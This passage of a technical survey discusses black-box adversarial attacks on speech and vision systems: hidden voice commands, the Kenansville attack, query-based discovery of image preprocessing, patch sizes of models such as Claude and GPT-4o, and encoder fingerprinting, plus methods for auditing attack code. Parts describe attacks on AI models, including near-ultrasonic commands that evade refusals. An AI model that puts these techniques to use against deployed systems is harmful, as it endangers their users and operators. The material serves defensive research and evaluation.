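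The attacker assumes that the target uses some transform of this type, but not that it uses MFCCs or any specific settings. She queries the target to find settings that work. In the notation of the exact formulation, S contains the task and an assumption about the type of transform, and F takes a recording and returns text. Both are in the threat model, so the assumption about the transform is not hidden.

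The threat model of the 2019 attack is less direct, and readers have to piece together its assumption about the target from several places. It describes an attacker who is familiar with speech processing and whose changes exploit assumptions built into voice systems. The claim that nearly all such systems rely on a small set of standard features appears in the introduction instead.

Carlini, Mishra and colleagues also measured success more strictly, by counting how often two phones recognised a command played with background noise. The phones recognised the disguised "OK Google" in 95% of trials, "turn on airplane mode" in 45% and "call 911" in 40%. People recognised the first two 22% and 24% of the time, but 94% of them understood "call 911", so that command was hardly hidden.

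In 2023, Wu, Ma and colleagues tested their own version of this attack on five commercial services, and it succeeded with all ten commands on each service. They submitted sound files directly and needed only one successful recording per command, so their result doesn't show that the attack had become more reliable since 2016.

### Removing the quiet parts of speech

In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) wanted the opposite effect, speech that people understand but machines don't. They imagine a dissident who wants to stop a government from automatically transcribing phone calls. The title comes from a recogniser that transcribed "No Evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida.

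The attack splits a recording into tones, deletes those whose magnitude is below a threshold, and recombines the rest. In the four-sample example, deleting the tone with magnitude 2 turns [1, 2, 3, 4] into [1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5]. The attacker then adjusts the threshold by binary search to find the smallest deletion that makes the target mistranscribe the recording. This takes at most 15 queries per word.

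Under the threat model, the attacker knows nothing about the target's model, and the defender can choose any preprocessing and feature extraction. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues explain that they attack the stages before the model because these are similar across systems. But the attack also requires the model to depend on quiet sounds that people don't need to understand speech. This assumption concerns what models have learned, and it could become false even if feature extraction never changed.

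A dissident probably can't query the government's system, so she would have to build her recordings on another recogniser. The published transfer rates for this case come from a variant that splits the sound into components other than pure tones. They range from 42% to 87% for recordings built on Google's model for phone calls, and from 3% to 31% for those built on DeepSpeech 1.

However, these rates are estimates. To estimate transfer to a second system, the researchers averaged the distortion of the recordings that had fooled it, then calculated what share of the first system's recordings were at least that distorted. Submitting those recordings to the second system would have been a better test, because two recordings can be equally distorted in different ways.

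### Four attacks in one survey

Hadi Abdullah was the first author of both 2019 papers and of the 2020 survey whose five-component definition counts an attacker as black-box if she knows only the task. That survey, by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, labels the attacks as follows:

| Attack | Queries listed | Output used | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window reversal and related changes, 2019 | 10 | Text | Black |
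| *Hidden Voice Commands*, black-box version | Not given | Text | Black |
| Kenansville | 15 | Text | No |
| Taori and colleagues | Not given | Probabilities | Gray |

The survey's "No" for Kenansville means no-box. The label describes only what the attacker knows, so it is consistent with the 15 queries listed beside it. But a no-box attacker isn't supposed to know even the target's task, and the Kenansville attacker can't check for transcription errors without knowing that the target transcribes speech. The survey's example of a no-box attacker also has no access to the target. The label fits the dissident who can't send queries better than it fits the attack the researchers tested.

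Elsewhere in the survey, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues group Kenansville with the black-box attacks, which is also how Chen and colleagues classify it.

The survey labels the attack by Taori and colleagues "Gray" because it needs the target's output probabilities, but the survey defines grey-box by what the attacker knows about the target's components, not by what the target returns. The survey's text also lists the attack among black-box ones, and the paper's title calls its targets "black box audio systems".

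The survey labels Azure's speaker recognition grey-box because public documentation describes its feature extraction. This label also conflicts with the earlier papers. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues listed the feature extraction of both Azure services as unknown, and Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues wrote that no public information existed about the system's internals. The documentation may have appeared after those papers, or both groups may have missed it.

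The window-reversal attack used nothing from Azure's documentation, so publishing that documentation could not have made the attack any less black-box, judged by the information used to design it.

### Knowledge of a class and knowledge of a target

The case for calling window reversal black-box, and the limit on what that label establishes, can be set out in four premises:

1. The attack's design uses only facts about speech systems as a class, mainly that they keep magnitudes and discard phase.
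2. Facts about a class are not facts about this target.
3. The attack can be expected to work only if the target belongs to the class.
4. A particular target may not belong to it.

The first premise is true of the method. The attacker learns the window length, the only setting specific to the target, from queries that she includes in her query count.

The second premise separates this attack from one that uses a copied malware feature list. As with a guessed list, the attacker would have assumed the same about any other target of this type. Anyone who knows that the target transcribes speech can guess from a textbook that it probably uses Fourier magnitudes. One could object that this guess is already partial knowledge of the target's feature extraction, which would make the attacker grey-box under the survey's definition. But if such a guess counted as inside knowledge, hardly any competent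 attacker would be black-box.

The third and fourth premises together imply that the assumption can be false for a given target, as high-frequency addition shows. A system that takes 16,000 samples per second cannot represent a tone above 8,000 hertz. If its hardware has no filter to remove the tone before sampling, the tone reappears at a lower frequency. A 9,000-hertz tone would appear at 7,000 hertz, where it could interfere with the command. An attacker who expected the tone to vanish, as it does in most systems, would be wrong about this system.

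If the attacker guesses the target's class wrongly, the attack is still black-box, but it fails. The attacker would probably find out within about ten queries, whereas the dissident, who has no queries, might never know. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues call their attack "universal" and argue that it should work on future systems because those systems will use the same publicly known features. Their tests are good evidence about the 12 systems they tested, but for an untested system, the argument is only as strong as the evidence that it processes sound in a similar way.

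General knowledge of speech processing was especially useful because surrogate models worked poorly. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues found that gradient-based adversarial examples almost never transferred between speech recognisers, even when two had the same architecture, training data and random seed. Chen and colleagues disputed this and demonstrated transfer from DeepSpeech to Microsoft's Bing service. In the 2023 tests, an older gradient attack built on DeepSpeech failed on all ten commands at all five commercial services, while the 2016 and 2019 signal-processing attacks succeeded on all of them.

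### Systems that learn their own features

The best way to test the class assumption is to attack a system outside the class. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues thought Mozilla DeepSpeech was such a system, describing it as end-to-end, with no predefined signal processing. In an end-to-end system, one network learns to do most of the work that engineers once divided into separate stages.

But they also write that DeepSpeech takes spectrograms as input. A spectrogram records the magnitudes of the tones in successive frames, so the Fourier transform has already happened. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues say the Mozilla version they tested used MFCCs, and Wu, Ma and colleagues also list it among systems that use them. A system called "end-to-end" therefore may not read the raw waveform, and DeepSpeech's failure to resist the attack is little evidence about systems that do.

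Wav2Vec2 is a better test, because its network learns features directly from the waveform. Wu, Ma and colleagues attacked it with their own method, KenKu, which looks for a sound x′ whose MFCCs are close to those of a spoken command y. It minimises

‖MFCC(x′) − MFCC(y)‖² + λ · L_p,

where L_p is small when x′ hides the command well, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. The attacker can compute all of this without the target, and uses queries only to choose λ and check the results. The threat model says that she does not know the target's preprocessing. KenKu succeeded on all ten commands against Wav2Vec2, as it did against systems that used MFCCs or power spectra.

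This suggests that the class of vulnerable systems is wider than those that compute MFCCs. Wav2Vec2 has no built-in step that discards phase, but training may have made it largely insensitive to phase, which carries little information about which words someone spoke. If so, the attack depends on how the target responds to sound rather than on which components it contains. That is still an assumption about the target, and it is harder to check from documentation than the presence of a component.

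The result does not prove that window reversal would work on Wav2Vec2, because KenKu makes different changes. There is some indirect evidence that it might, since *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (2022) found that neural recognisers tolerate reversed segments of about the same length as people do. But the 2021 work on reversed speech found that a recogniser often made mistakes when the segments were very short, and the attack needs very short segments to sound like noise.

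### Evidence on newer speech models

Kenansville has been less effective against newer recognisers. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) found that it did not significantly increase errors when the change had less than a hundredth of the power of the speech. Stronger changes were easy to hear. The paper suggests that the recordings used in the original tests may have been of lower quality, and so easier to disrupt.

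*DistriBlock* (2023) tested the Kenansville attack at three strengths on wav2vec models. On the Mandarin model, the word error rate was 62% at the strongest setting, 22% at the middle one and 5% at the weakest. Only the strongest counted as a real threat. Kenansville assumes that recognisers depend on quiet sounds, which was apparently less true of these systems than of those tested in 2019, even though an attacker would have declared the same knowledge of both.

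The hidden-command attacks from 2016 and 2019 still worked on commercial services in 2023, but mainly at close range when played aloud. Window reversal and its variants succeeded 63.3% of the time with a phone 10 centimetres from the speaker, and 20% at one metre. Those tests also allowed manual tuning for each command and each target. KenKu's results suggest how well hidden commands work without such tuning. With settings chosen on ten commands and then fixed, 94% of a set of 60 hidden commands succeeded when submitted as files.

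These results are too old to show how well the attacks would work against current speech models, which often pass sound to a large language model. The design of these models gives some reason to expect that the class assumption still holds. The audio language models in *GRM* (2026) first turn the waveform into a mel spectrogram with a Fourier transform and a mel filter, so they discard phase much as older recognisers did. But even with the same first step, the rest of the model might not recognise a badly distorted command.

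Recent attacks also rely on other features speech systems share. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) sends commands as near-ultrasonic sound, which ordinary microphones convert into speech the model can understand. In what the paper calls "pure black-box settings", up to 94% of its attempts on commercial systems avoided a refusal. The attack assumes a particular class of microphone, which a device with different hardware might not have.

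Preprocessing can also block an attack that works on the model alone. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong and Shen, 2025) studied attacks that make OpenAI's Whisper recogniser stop transcribing early, and found that a low-pass filter could be an effective defence.

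## Discovering preprocessing and encoders through queries

An attacker who suspects that a target filters, resizes or compresses its inputs can often find out by sending queries. Suppose the photo service shrinks every upload to 224×224 pixels using bilinear interpolation. An attacker's program can try several settings and work out from the labels which one the service uses. In the notation z′ = A^F(z, S, r), this attacker learns the setting from F's answers. If a researcher instead copies the setting from the service's code into his attack, it is an assumption and belongs to S, the knowledge held before the run.

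An attack can still be black-box if the attacker discovers the target's preprocessing or encoder through queries, but she has to declare how many queries she used for this and which candidate settings she started with. The starting list matters because she uses the queries only to choose among its entries. If the list contained only the correct setting, she already knew the answer before making any queries.

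### Testing a guess with a fragile pair

Sitawarin and colleagues developed a method of discovery that needs only labels:

1. The attacker finds two nearly identical pictures that get different labels.
2. She guesses the preprocessing, for example bilinear resizing to 224×224 pixels.
3. She alters both pictures in ways that the guessed preprocessing would erase completely.
4. She submits the altered pictures. If either label changes, she rejects the guess. If neither does, she tries new alterations until she is confident enough to accept it.

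For step 1, she can start with any two pictures that have different labels, such as a beagle and a teapot. She mixes them, taking each number at random from one or the other, and submits the mixture. The mixture then replaces whichever picture has the same label, which roughly halves the number of places where the two pictures differ. Once the pictures differ in a single number, she halves that difference until it is one brightness level. For an upload of 3,145,728 numbers, this takes about 22 halvings and then eight more. Sitawarin and colleagues put the whole search at about 40 queries.

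The two pictures now lie on opposite sides of the boundary, but so close to it that almost any further change that reaches the network will probably put them on the same side.

As an example of step 4, suppose an upload has a row of four pixels and the service keeps the second and fourth. If the attacker guesses that it keeps the first and third, she alters the second and fourth, expecting no effect. But the network receives only those two pixels, so one of the labels will probably change. If she guesses correctly, she alters only pixels that the service discards, and neither label can change.

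The attacker makes the alterations on her own computer, without querying the target. She changes a random pixel by one level, runs the guessed preprocessing, and keeps the change if the output stays exactly the same. She repeats this until the picture has changed a lot.

Real resizing software allows such exact matches. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) used them to make pairs of pictures that have different correct answers but look identical to a vision-language model after resizing. The model gave both pictures exactly the same scores in all 18 pairs they tested, and in none of 18 control pairs. When they instead calculated the changes as fractions and rounded them to valid brightness levels, all 72 attempts left about 1% of the resized numbers unequal. With a fragile pair, that difference could change a label and make the attacker reject a correct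 guess. The attacker can avoid this problem by running the guessed software after every change, as long as it does the same arithmetic as the target's software.

### How many trials are enough

A changed label refutes a guess, provided that the service always gives the same picture the same label. Unchanged labels are weaker evidence, because a wrong guess can also leave them unchanged. If a wrong guess changes the label in half of all trials, the probability of seeing no change is 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.0156 after six independent trials and 0.5⁷ ≈ 0.0078 after seven. Sitawarin and colleagues set the threshold at 0.01, so the attacker would need seven trials. She would need two if a wrong guess changed the label 90% of the time, and 44 if it did so only 10% of the time.

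Each trial uses two pictures, so seven trials take 14 queries. A wrong guess takes fewer, because she can drop it at the first changed label, after about two trials on average.

The threshold applies to one guess at a time, so the chance that some wrong guess survives grows with the length of the list. If the attacker tests 100 wrong guesses with seven trials each, the chance that at least one survives is about 54%. Doubling the number of trials to 14 reduces it to 0.6%. These figures also assume that the trials are independent, although they all start from the same fragile pair. She could use several pairs to be safer, but this would take more queries.

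### Query counts on hosted models

Sitawarin and colleagues tried the method on image classifiers that anyone can query through Hugging Face, a public repository of models. Most of these models come with a description of their preprocessing, so the researchers could check the method's answers. Each row of the table covers ten randomly chosen models.

| What the attacker considers possible | Average queries | Standard deviation |
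|---|---|---|
| Resizing to any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 | 543 |
| Any central crop | 52 | 1.3 |
| JPEG compression at any quality from 50 to 100 | 70 | 22.8 |
| Typical kinds of resizing only | 49 | 6.8 |

The first and last rows both concern resizing, but the attacker in the last row starts with far fewer candidates. Sitawarin and colleagues call preprocessing typical if at least two different models use it. Their list has seven sizes (224, 248, 256, 288, 299, 384 and 512 pixels) and two interpolation methods (bilinear and bicubic), which makes 14 candidates. Combining every size from 200 to 800 pixels with the same two methods would make 1,202. The attacker uses prior knowledge of what developers usually do to rule out 1,188 of them before her first query.

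That knowledge reduces the number of queries needed for the discovery by a factor of about 13, counting the 40 or so used to find the fragile pair. The search itself falls from roughly 590 queries to nine. Nine queries are too few for seven trials on even one guess, so wrong guesses must usually have changed a label much more than half the time.

This list of sizes belongs in S, like the list of plausible preprocessing in the face-recognition attack, even though any outsider could compile it. If the target is one of the two models whose sizes were added to the list, the list already contains the target's size.

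Crops also take few queries to identify, because an attacker can find the size by binary search. She tests a guess by altering only pixels outside it. If the guess is too large, the service discards all the altered pixels and the guess passes, so she tries a smaller one. If it is too small, some of her changes reach the network and the guess fails, so she tries a larger one.

Many services both resize and crop images. The attacker can identify one operation first, treating the other as part of the unknown network, and then use the result to identify the second. With suitable sizes, resizing then cropping can give almost the same picture as cropping then resizing, so she may find a different sequence from the one in the service's code. This doesn't affect her attack, which needs only a sequence with the same effect.

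### When the true preprocessing is not on the list

If the attacker's list doesn't contain the true preprocessing, every guess should fail, and the method returns no answer. This is useful because she then knows she must widen the list or attack without knowing the preprocessing.

The method can also accept a wrong guess or reject a right one. A wrong guess may pass by chance, or because it is a crop that is too large. If the service adds random noise to its inputs, a label may change even when the guess is right, and the attacker then rejects the true preprocessing. Rejecting every guess therefore doesn't prove that the service uses something unusual.

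### Recognising how deployed services resize

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested a list of resizing methods on commercial services using downscaling attacks, in which a hidden picture appears only under the right kind of resizing. The list covered 100 sizes, two software libraries and three interpolation methods, for a total of 600 combinations. Each test picture hid a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat, each set to appear under a different combination, so 150 queries covered the whole list. If the service returned "zebra", it was probably using the combination that reveals the zebra.

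Researchers concluded that Microsoft's Azure service resized pictures to 227 pixels, Baidu's to 256, and Aliyun's and Tencent's to 224. The services kept these details hidden, so the evidence is indirect. The researchers made 935 more pictures based on the inferred settings, and the three Chinese services gave all of them the label expected under those settings.

The older search covered sizes from 201 to 300 pixels because the input sizes of popular networks at the time fell in that range. Two of the seven sizes on the 2023 list, 384 and 512, lie outside it, so the older search should have returned nothing for a service that used either one.

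*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a test for identifying how images are resized in newer systems, including several Google products built on Gemini. The researchers used images of checkerboards, concentric circles, bands and slanted edges, which resizing methods distort differently, for example by blurring an edge or adding faint echoes beside it. They report that they could typically identify both the algorithm and the software that implemented it from these distortions. The three main algorithms were nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic, as implemented in libraries such as Pillow and OpenCV. The researchers give no query counts or error rates to show how efficient or reliable the test is, and they call for more effective ways to identify resizing.

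### Finding the patch size from counting errors

*Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that reveals the size of the square patches a vision-language model cuts pictures into. The tester asks the model to count the cells in a six-by-six grid of coloured squares. If the patches are 16 pixels wide and the cells are 32, the edges between cells fall between patches, so each patch has a single colour, and the model often miscounts. With cells of 35 pixels, many patches contain an edge, and counting is easier.

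The attacker tries many cell sizes and looks for regular drops in accuracy. For Claude 3.7, accuracy dropped at 28, 42, 56, 70 and 84 pixels, which suggests a patch size of 14. For GPT-4.1-mini, it dropped at 32, 48, 64 and 80, which suggests 16. The same test gave 16 for Qwen3-VL, an open model whose configuration anyone can check.

The Claude result is also evidence against one explanation for why Zhao and colleagues' large-patch surrogates worked best on Claude 3.7, which is that the model's own encoder used large patches.

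GPT-4o showed no regular drops. Hu and colleagues suspected that it resized every picture to one fixed size, which would stretch or shrink the cells along with the rest of the grid. They therefore placed the grid in the corner of a black canvas L pixels wide. If the model resizes the canvas to S pixels and uses patches of P pixels (here S is a size, not the attacker's prior knowledge), accuracy should drop whenever the cell size is a multiple of

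T = P · L / S.

On a canvas of 448 pixels, the drops came every 14 pixels, so S/P = 448/14 = 32. At that ratio, the drops should come every 15, 16 and 17 pixels on canvases of 480, 512 and 544 pixels, and the experiment confirmed all three.

The ratio alone doesn't give the size, since 448/14, 480/15, 512/16 and 544/17 are all 32. To choose among them, Hu and colleagues resized pictures to each candidate size before submitting them. Resizing to the size the model already uses should change its answers least. In the comparison between 512 and 448, the answer matched the original only at 512 for 320 pictures and only at 448 for 109. The other 771 were ties. The test statistic is

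z = (320 − 109) / √(320 + 109) ≈ 10.2,

far above their threshold of about 3.1. The 512-pixel candidate also beat the other two clearly, so they concluded that GPT-4o resizes to 512 pixels and uses 16-pixel patches.

This last step again depends on a list of four candidates. The list leaves out 256 pixels with 8-pixel patches and 1,024 pixels with 32-pixel patches, which also have a ratio of 32. The experiment shows that 512 is the best of the four, but the argument against sizes outside the list relies on what designers usually choose.

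Hu and colleagues state two other assumptions. One is that the model doesn't crop pictures, which an attacker can check by placing text near the edges and asking the model to read it. The other is that the model keeps square pictures square when it resizes them. If a system chooses crops according to content or varies its resizing at random, there may be no single size to find, and they say the correct answer is then "non-identifiable".

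The test needs far more queries than the one for classifiers. One sweep covers about 40 cell sizes with 1,200 pictures each, or 48,000 queries. About 200 pictures per size are enough to see the pattern, which reduces a sweep to 8,000 queries and its price to between $10 and $50. Testing GPT-4o took at least five sweeps, one without a canvas and four with. But because the method uses averages, it works even when a model answers the same question differently each time. An attacker has to run the test only once per model, unless the company changes the preprocessing.

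### Identifying the encoder behind a service

Queries can also reveal which public encoder a service was built on, which would give the attacker a surrogate that shares most of the target's layers. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) did this for image classifiers using only the top label. For each candidate encoder, the method pairs ordinary images with synthetic ones made so that the encoder gives both nearly the same output. If the service usually gives both images in a pair the same label, it probably uses that encoder. If no candidate reaches a set proportion of matches, the method returns "NULL".

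Their attacker needs the candidates' weights to compute the synthetic pictures. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, removed that requirement, so the attacker only has to be able to query each candidate:

1. She chooses ten ordinary photographs.
2. For each candidate, she starts from random noise and changes it until the encoder gives it nearly the same numbers as one of the photographs. She makes five such pictures per photograph, or 50 per candidate.
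3. She submits the photographs and the synthetic pictures to the target service. A candidate's score is the percentage of its synthetic pictures that get the same answer as the matching photograph.
4. She subtracts the average score of all candidates from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If exactly one candidate ends up above 1.7, she names it. Otherwise she gives no answer.

Step 2 takes about a million queries per candidate, at an estimated cost of $100, but all of them go to the candidate encoder. With six candidates, the target receives 310 queries. A paper should report both counts, since the queries to the candidate encoders determine what the attacker pays, while the target's owner could notice only those sent to the target.

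Fu and colleagues tested 18 classification services, built from six encoders and three datasets. The method identified the right encoder in 16 cases and gave no answer in the other two. They then removed the true encoder from the list of candidates for the six services trained on CIFAR-10. The method correctly gave no answer for five but named a wrong encoder for the sixth, although the paper's introduction says that the method never does this.

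The mistake happened because the rule compares candidates only with each other. In the published scores, one of the five remaining candidates matched on a single picture out of 50 and the other four matched on none, which was enough to give a value of 1.79. Applying the rule to the published scores for Food-101, a dataset of food photographs, gives a second wrong answer when the true encoder is missing. Also requiring a minimum score, as Chen and colleagues do, would prevent mistakes based on a single match, but it would reject some correct answers too, because on one Food-101 service the true encoder matched on only one picture.

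The length of the list also matters, because with N candidates the highest possible value is (N − 1)/√N, which is 2.04 for six candidates and 1.5 for four. An attacker with only four candidates could therefore never identify the encoder by this rule.

The researchers also tested LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open vision-language model whose encoder is publicly known. It answers in sentences instead of labels, so they asked it to rate how similar each synthetic picture was to its photograph, from 0 to 1. The seven candidate encoders were all versions of CLIP or its open reproduction, OpenCLIP. The true encoder scored 0.73, and the next best scored 0.66. The true encoder's value under the rule was 1.88, enough to identify it. With that encoder removed, the highest value was 1.52, so the method correctly gave no answer, though without much margin.

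*The TellTail of Embeddings* (Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) extends encoder identification to text, in systems that search a collection of documents and may pass the results to a language model to write an answer. An encoder determines which passages match a question. When the system shows those passages, the attacker collects them, runs the same questions through each candidate encoder, and looks for the one that retrieves the same passages. When the system shows only the written answer, the attacker writes questions designed to make only one candidate retrieve passages on a chosen topic.

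The test covered 53 encoders, of which the attacker had only 19. The method can return "unknown" if the evidence indicates that the encoder is not one of the 19, or abstain if the evidence is inconclusive. It was right every time with full rankings, 94.3% of the time with the top three passages unordered, and 92.5% of the time with only written answers. If a correct "unknown" counts as a success, as the paper's statement of the attacker's goal implies, always answering "unknown" would be right for 34 of the 53 encoders, or 64%.

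## Checks on whether an attack uses only input-output access

An attacker can find a photo service's input size with about 50 queries, while a researcher can copy it from the service's code. Both may then run the same program, so the finished attack doesn't show where the number came from. Anyone checking the attack has to trace the number's origin or run more experiments. Tracing should come first because it takes less work and shows which parts of the attack need an experiment.

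### Tracing every quantity in ten lines of code

Suppose a paper declares an attacker who knows nothing about the photo service's network. She may upload 1,000 pictures, and for each one the service returns the most likely label and its confidence. She may change the brightness of each pixel by at most 0.05. The paper comes with this code:

```
 1  x = load("beagle.jpg")
 2  x = resize(x, 224, 224, "bilinear")
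 3  x = (x - MEAN) / STD
 4  best, lowest = x, model(x)["beagle"]
 5  for i in 1 to 1000:
 6      trial = x + 0.2 * random_signs(size of x)
 7      p = model(trial)["beagle"]
 8      if p < lowest:
 9          best, lowest = trial, p
10  return best
```

The program shrinks the photograph and standardises it by subtracting the average brightness of the training pictures and dividing by their standard deviation. It then tries 1,000 patterns of random noise and keeps the one that most lowers the confidence in "beagle". This attack is crude, but better ones follow the same order of steps. Wu and colleagues' list of attacks that change the picture after resizing it includes three from 2024 and 2025.

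An auditor lists every quantity in the attack program and traces each one to a query, an assumption in the threat model, or a source the paper doesn't mention.

| Quantity | Line | Source | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle photograph | 1 | The attacker | Allowed |
| Size 224, bilinear method | 2 | The target's code | Undeclared knowledge |
| MEAN and STD | 3 | The target's training settings | Undeclared knowledge |
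| Block of numbers given to the network | 4, 7 | Direct access to the network | Undeclared access |
| Confidence in "beagle" | 4, 7 | The network's complete output | Declared only while "beagle" is the top label |
| Limit of 1,000 | 5 | The threat model | Exceeded by one, because line 4 is also a query |
| Noise size 0.2 | 6 | Unknown | Needs a record of earlier trials |
| Random signs | 6 | A random number generator | Allowed |

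The confidence in "beagle" matters little, because the attack has already succeeded once another label ranks first. Declaring the size and the bilinear method would make line 2 acceptable, since a customer who knew them could shrink her own photograph. Line 3 would still be unacceptable even if MEAN and STD were declared, because customers cannot upload standardised numbers.

Standardising also obscures the size of the change. With a standard deviation of 0.225, which is typical for ImageNet networks, adding noise of 0.2 to the standardised values changes the brightness by 0.045. This is within the limit but can still produce values that an ordinary image file cannot store.

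The simplest repair is to add the noise to the full-size photograph, clip the result to valid brightness levels, save it as a PNG file and upload it. The program then no longer uses the size, the resizing method or the two constants.

Information about the target can be hidden in choices that don't look like quantities, such as which pictures to test or which random seed to report. If the researchers tested only pictures that the target labels correctly, they used one query per picture to select them. If they tried 100 random seeds and published the best one, their choice of seed contains information about the target, and they should count the queries from the other 99 runs.

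### What reviewers find in papers and code

The auditor has to read the code as well as the paper, because the two often disagree. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to compare 36 machine-learning papers from the 2026 ICML conference with their released code. The agents recorded 238 contradictions, including 41 about settings such as the learning rate, 40 about data and 30 about the evaluation procedure. One paper gave a learning rate that was a tenth of the one in its code. These papers are not specifically about attacks, but an attack's step size or image size could differ between paper and code in the same way.

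AI agents can do much of this work, though they miss things. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues had two AI auditors check 818 results that other agents had produced by rerunning experiments. Human reviewers judged 39 of the results invalid, for example because an agent had reported a projected running time as a measured one. The auditors caught 31 and 24 of these, and each wrongly flagged four valid results. Each auditor used one agent to find violations and another to try to refute each finding, which would also work well for auditing attack code.

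Conference reviewers who only rerun the code will not find a hidden assumption. The ten-line program would reproduce the published success rate because the undeclared knowledge is part of the code. Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) note in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* that such reviews often miss flaws in method. They cite an earlier study of 30 security papers, which found that 60% relied on an inappropriate threat model.

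Heye and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to look for ten common flaws in a paper's text. It detected seven of them, including inappropriate threat models, with at least 90% accuracy, although they tested it on only about 20 papers. It did little better than chance at detecting biased choices of settings, which the human reviewers had also usually been unable to judge from the text. An auditor who wants to know where the noise size of 0.2 came from will therefore probably need the researchers' records of earlier runs.

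### Running the target as a separate service

An experimenter can prevent many undeclared forms of access by running the target outside the attack's program, either on another machine or in an isolated container on the same one. The target accepts only files a customer could upload, such as JPEG and PNG pictures, and returns only the fields declared in the threat model. The experimenter logs every file and every answer.

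DeepAPI, a test service that Wu and colleagues built, is free software that offers three well-known ImageNet classifiers. It can return labels alone or the top one, three, five or ten classes with their probabilities. Running such a service avoids commercial fees. Wu and colleagues put the price of Google Cloud Vision at about $1 per 1,000 requests, so an attack on 1,000 pictures with 1,000 queries each would cost about $1,000.

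*Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) describes a stricter arrangement for a competition. Entrants submitted their attacks as packaged software, and the organisers ran each attack and each target in isolation, so that the two could communicate only with each other, through a narrow web interface. An attack could make 1,000 queries per picture, after which the interface returned an error.

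For malware, the equivalent service would accept programs but not feature vectors. A 2025 Android malware competition, described in *DeepTrust* (2025), at least tested detectors separately against attacks that change feature vectors (feature-space) and attacks that change programs (problem-space).

The ten-line program fails this check at line 4, where it submits a block of standardised numbers and the service rejects them. The malware researcher's code would also fail, because it called the scanner's feature extractor between queries and could not access it here. The log also includes the tuning queries that papers often leave out, provided that it covers the whole development of the attack and the researchers have no other copy of the target.

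The service can't detect knowledge of the target that is built into the attack. A researcher could rewrite the program to shrink the photograph to 224 pixels, add noise and save the result as a PNG file. The service would accept every upload, even though the size and resizing method still came from the service's code. It would also accept an adversarial example computed in advance from the target's weights.

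An attack that uses only input-output access can still succeed less often when run through a service, because compression may erase the changes it tries or the full-size picture may be harder to search. A lower success rate alone is therefore not evidence of a leak, unlike a rejected file or a request for an undeclared field.

A separate service can be too slow for a large experiment. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) instead puts a software wrapper around the target inside the same program. The wrapper counts every use of the network and every gradient calculation without changing the attack's code. It works well for catching mistakes, but it is weaker than a separate machine because code in the same program may be able to reach the network inside the wrapper.

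### Replaying the recorded answers

The log makes another check possible. If the target affects the attack only through its answers, repeating those answers should reproduce the run. Replay is a deduction from that requirement, not an established protocol, and it could work like this:

1. The tester fixes the random seed, runs the attack against the real target and saves every query and answer in order.
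2. The tester starts again from a clean copy of the attack and swaps the target's files for those of a different network with the same layout.
3. Whenever the attack sends a query, the tester compares it with the saved one and returns the saved answer.
4. The tester stops at the first query that differs, or compares the final pictures if none does.

The second step is essential because an attack that secretly read the original weights would repeat itself exactly if they stayed in place. With different weights, its queries should change, just as the attack that read the weights of two equivalent malware scanners treated the scanners differently.

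A mismatch can also reveal less obvious channels. An attack that measures the target's response time may behave differently with the saved answers because they arrive at different times.

Replay doesn't detect information the attack had beforehand, so a script that prints a stored adversarial example passes. The ten-line program also passes, because it uses the network only through the network's answers. Replay doesn't test whether queries are legitimate, and no customer could submit the blocks of numbers that this program sends.

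Uncontrolled randomness is the most likely cause of a false alarm. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order on each run. A tiny difference can reverse a comparison between two trial pictures, which changes every later query.

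The tester can rule out randomness as the cause of different queries by replaying the same answers twice with the original weights and twice with the substitute weights. If two runs with the same weights produce different queries, the tester needs to control the randomness first. If the queries change only when the weights change, the attack is reading the weights.

Attacks that send several queries at once cause a similar problem, because the answers may come back in a different order. Brendel and colleagues required each target to be deterministic and to keep no memory of earlier queries, so a tester can look up each saved answer by the submitted picture instead of by its place in the sequence.

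### Blocking the target's gradients

When an attack and its target run in the same program, the attack may compute gradients through the target, perhaps because a programmer reused code from a white-box attack. A tester can check for this by blocking the gradients without changing the target's outputs. An attack that uses only the outputs should behave exactly as before, but one that relied on the gradients will probably fail.

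Cinà and colleagues already use a similar wrapper for another purpose. Their benchmark tests gradient attacks and gives each one a fixed budget. When an attack has used up its budget, the wrapper sets the gradients to zero and, if the attack is untargeted, replaces the target's prediction with the correct one. To test a black-box claim, the wrapper would have to set the gradients to zero from the first query and leave the predictions alone. It could also record any attempt to calculate a gradient, which would be more direct evidence of gradient use than a fall in the success rate.

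It might seem easier to rearrange the network's internal weights and see whether the attack notices, but this would miss the leak. Take a small network with two internal units:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2 · max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, 3x₁ − x₂).

For the input (1, 2), the output is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. Both units are active, so the gradient is 2 · (1, 1) − (3, −1) = (−1, 3). If the tester swaps the two units, the weights appear in a different order in the file, but the network computes the same function, so its output is still 5 and its gradient is still (−1, 3). Any two networks that give the same output for every input have the same gradients, so an attack that uses gradients gets the same values from both. Rearranging the weights therefore exposes only an attack that reads them by their position.

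A tester who wants to mislead the attack instead of blocking it needs a target that agrees with the original on every valid picture but not between valid brightness levels. One way is to add a small term to the output for each pixel x of the upload:

± 0.001 · sin(510πx),

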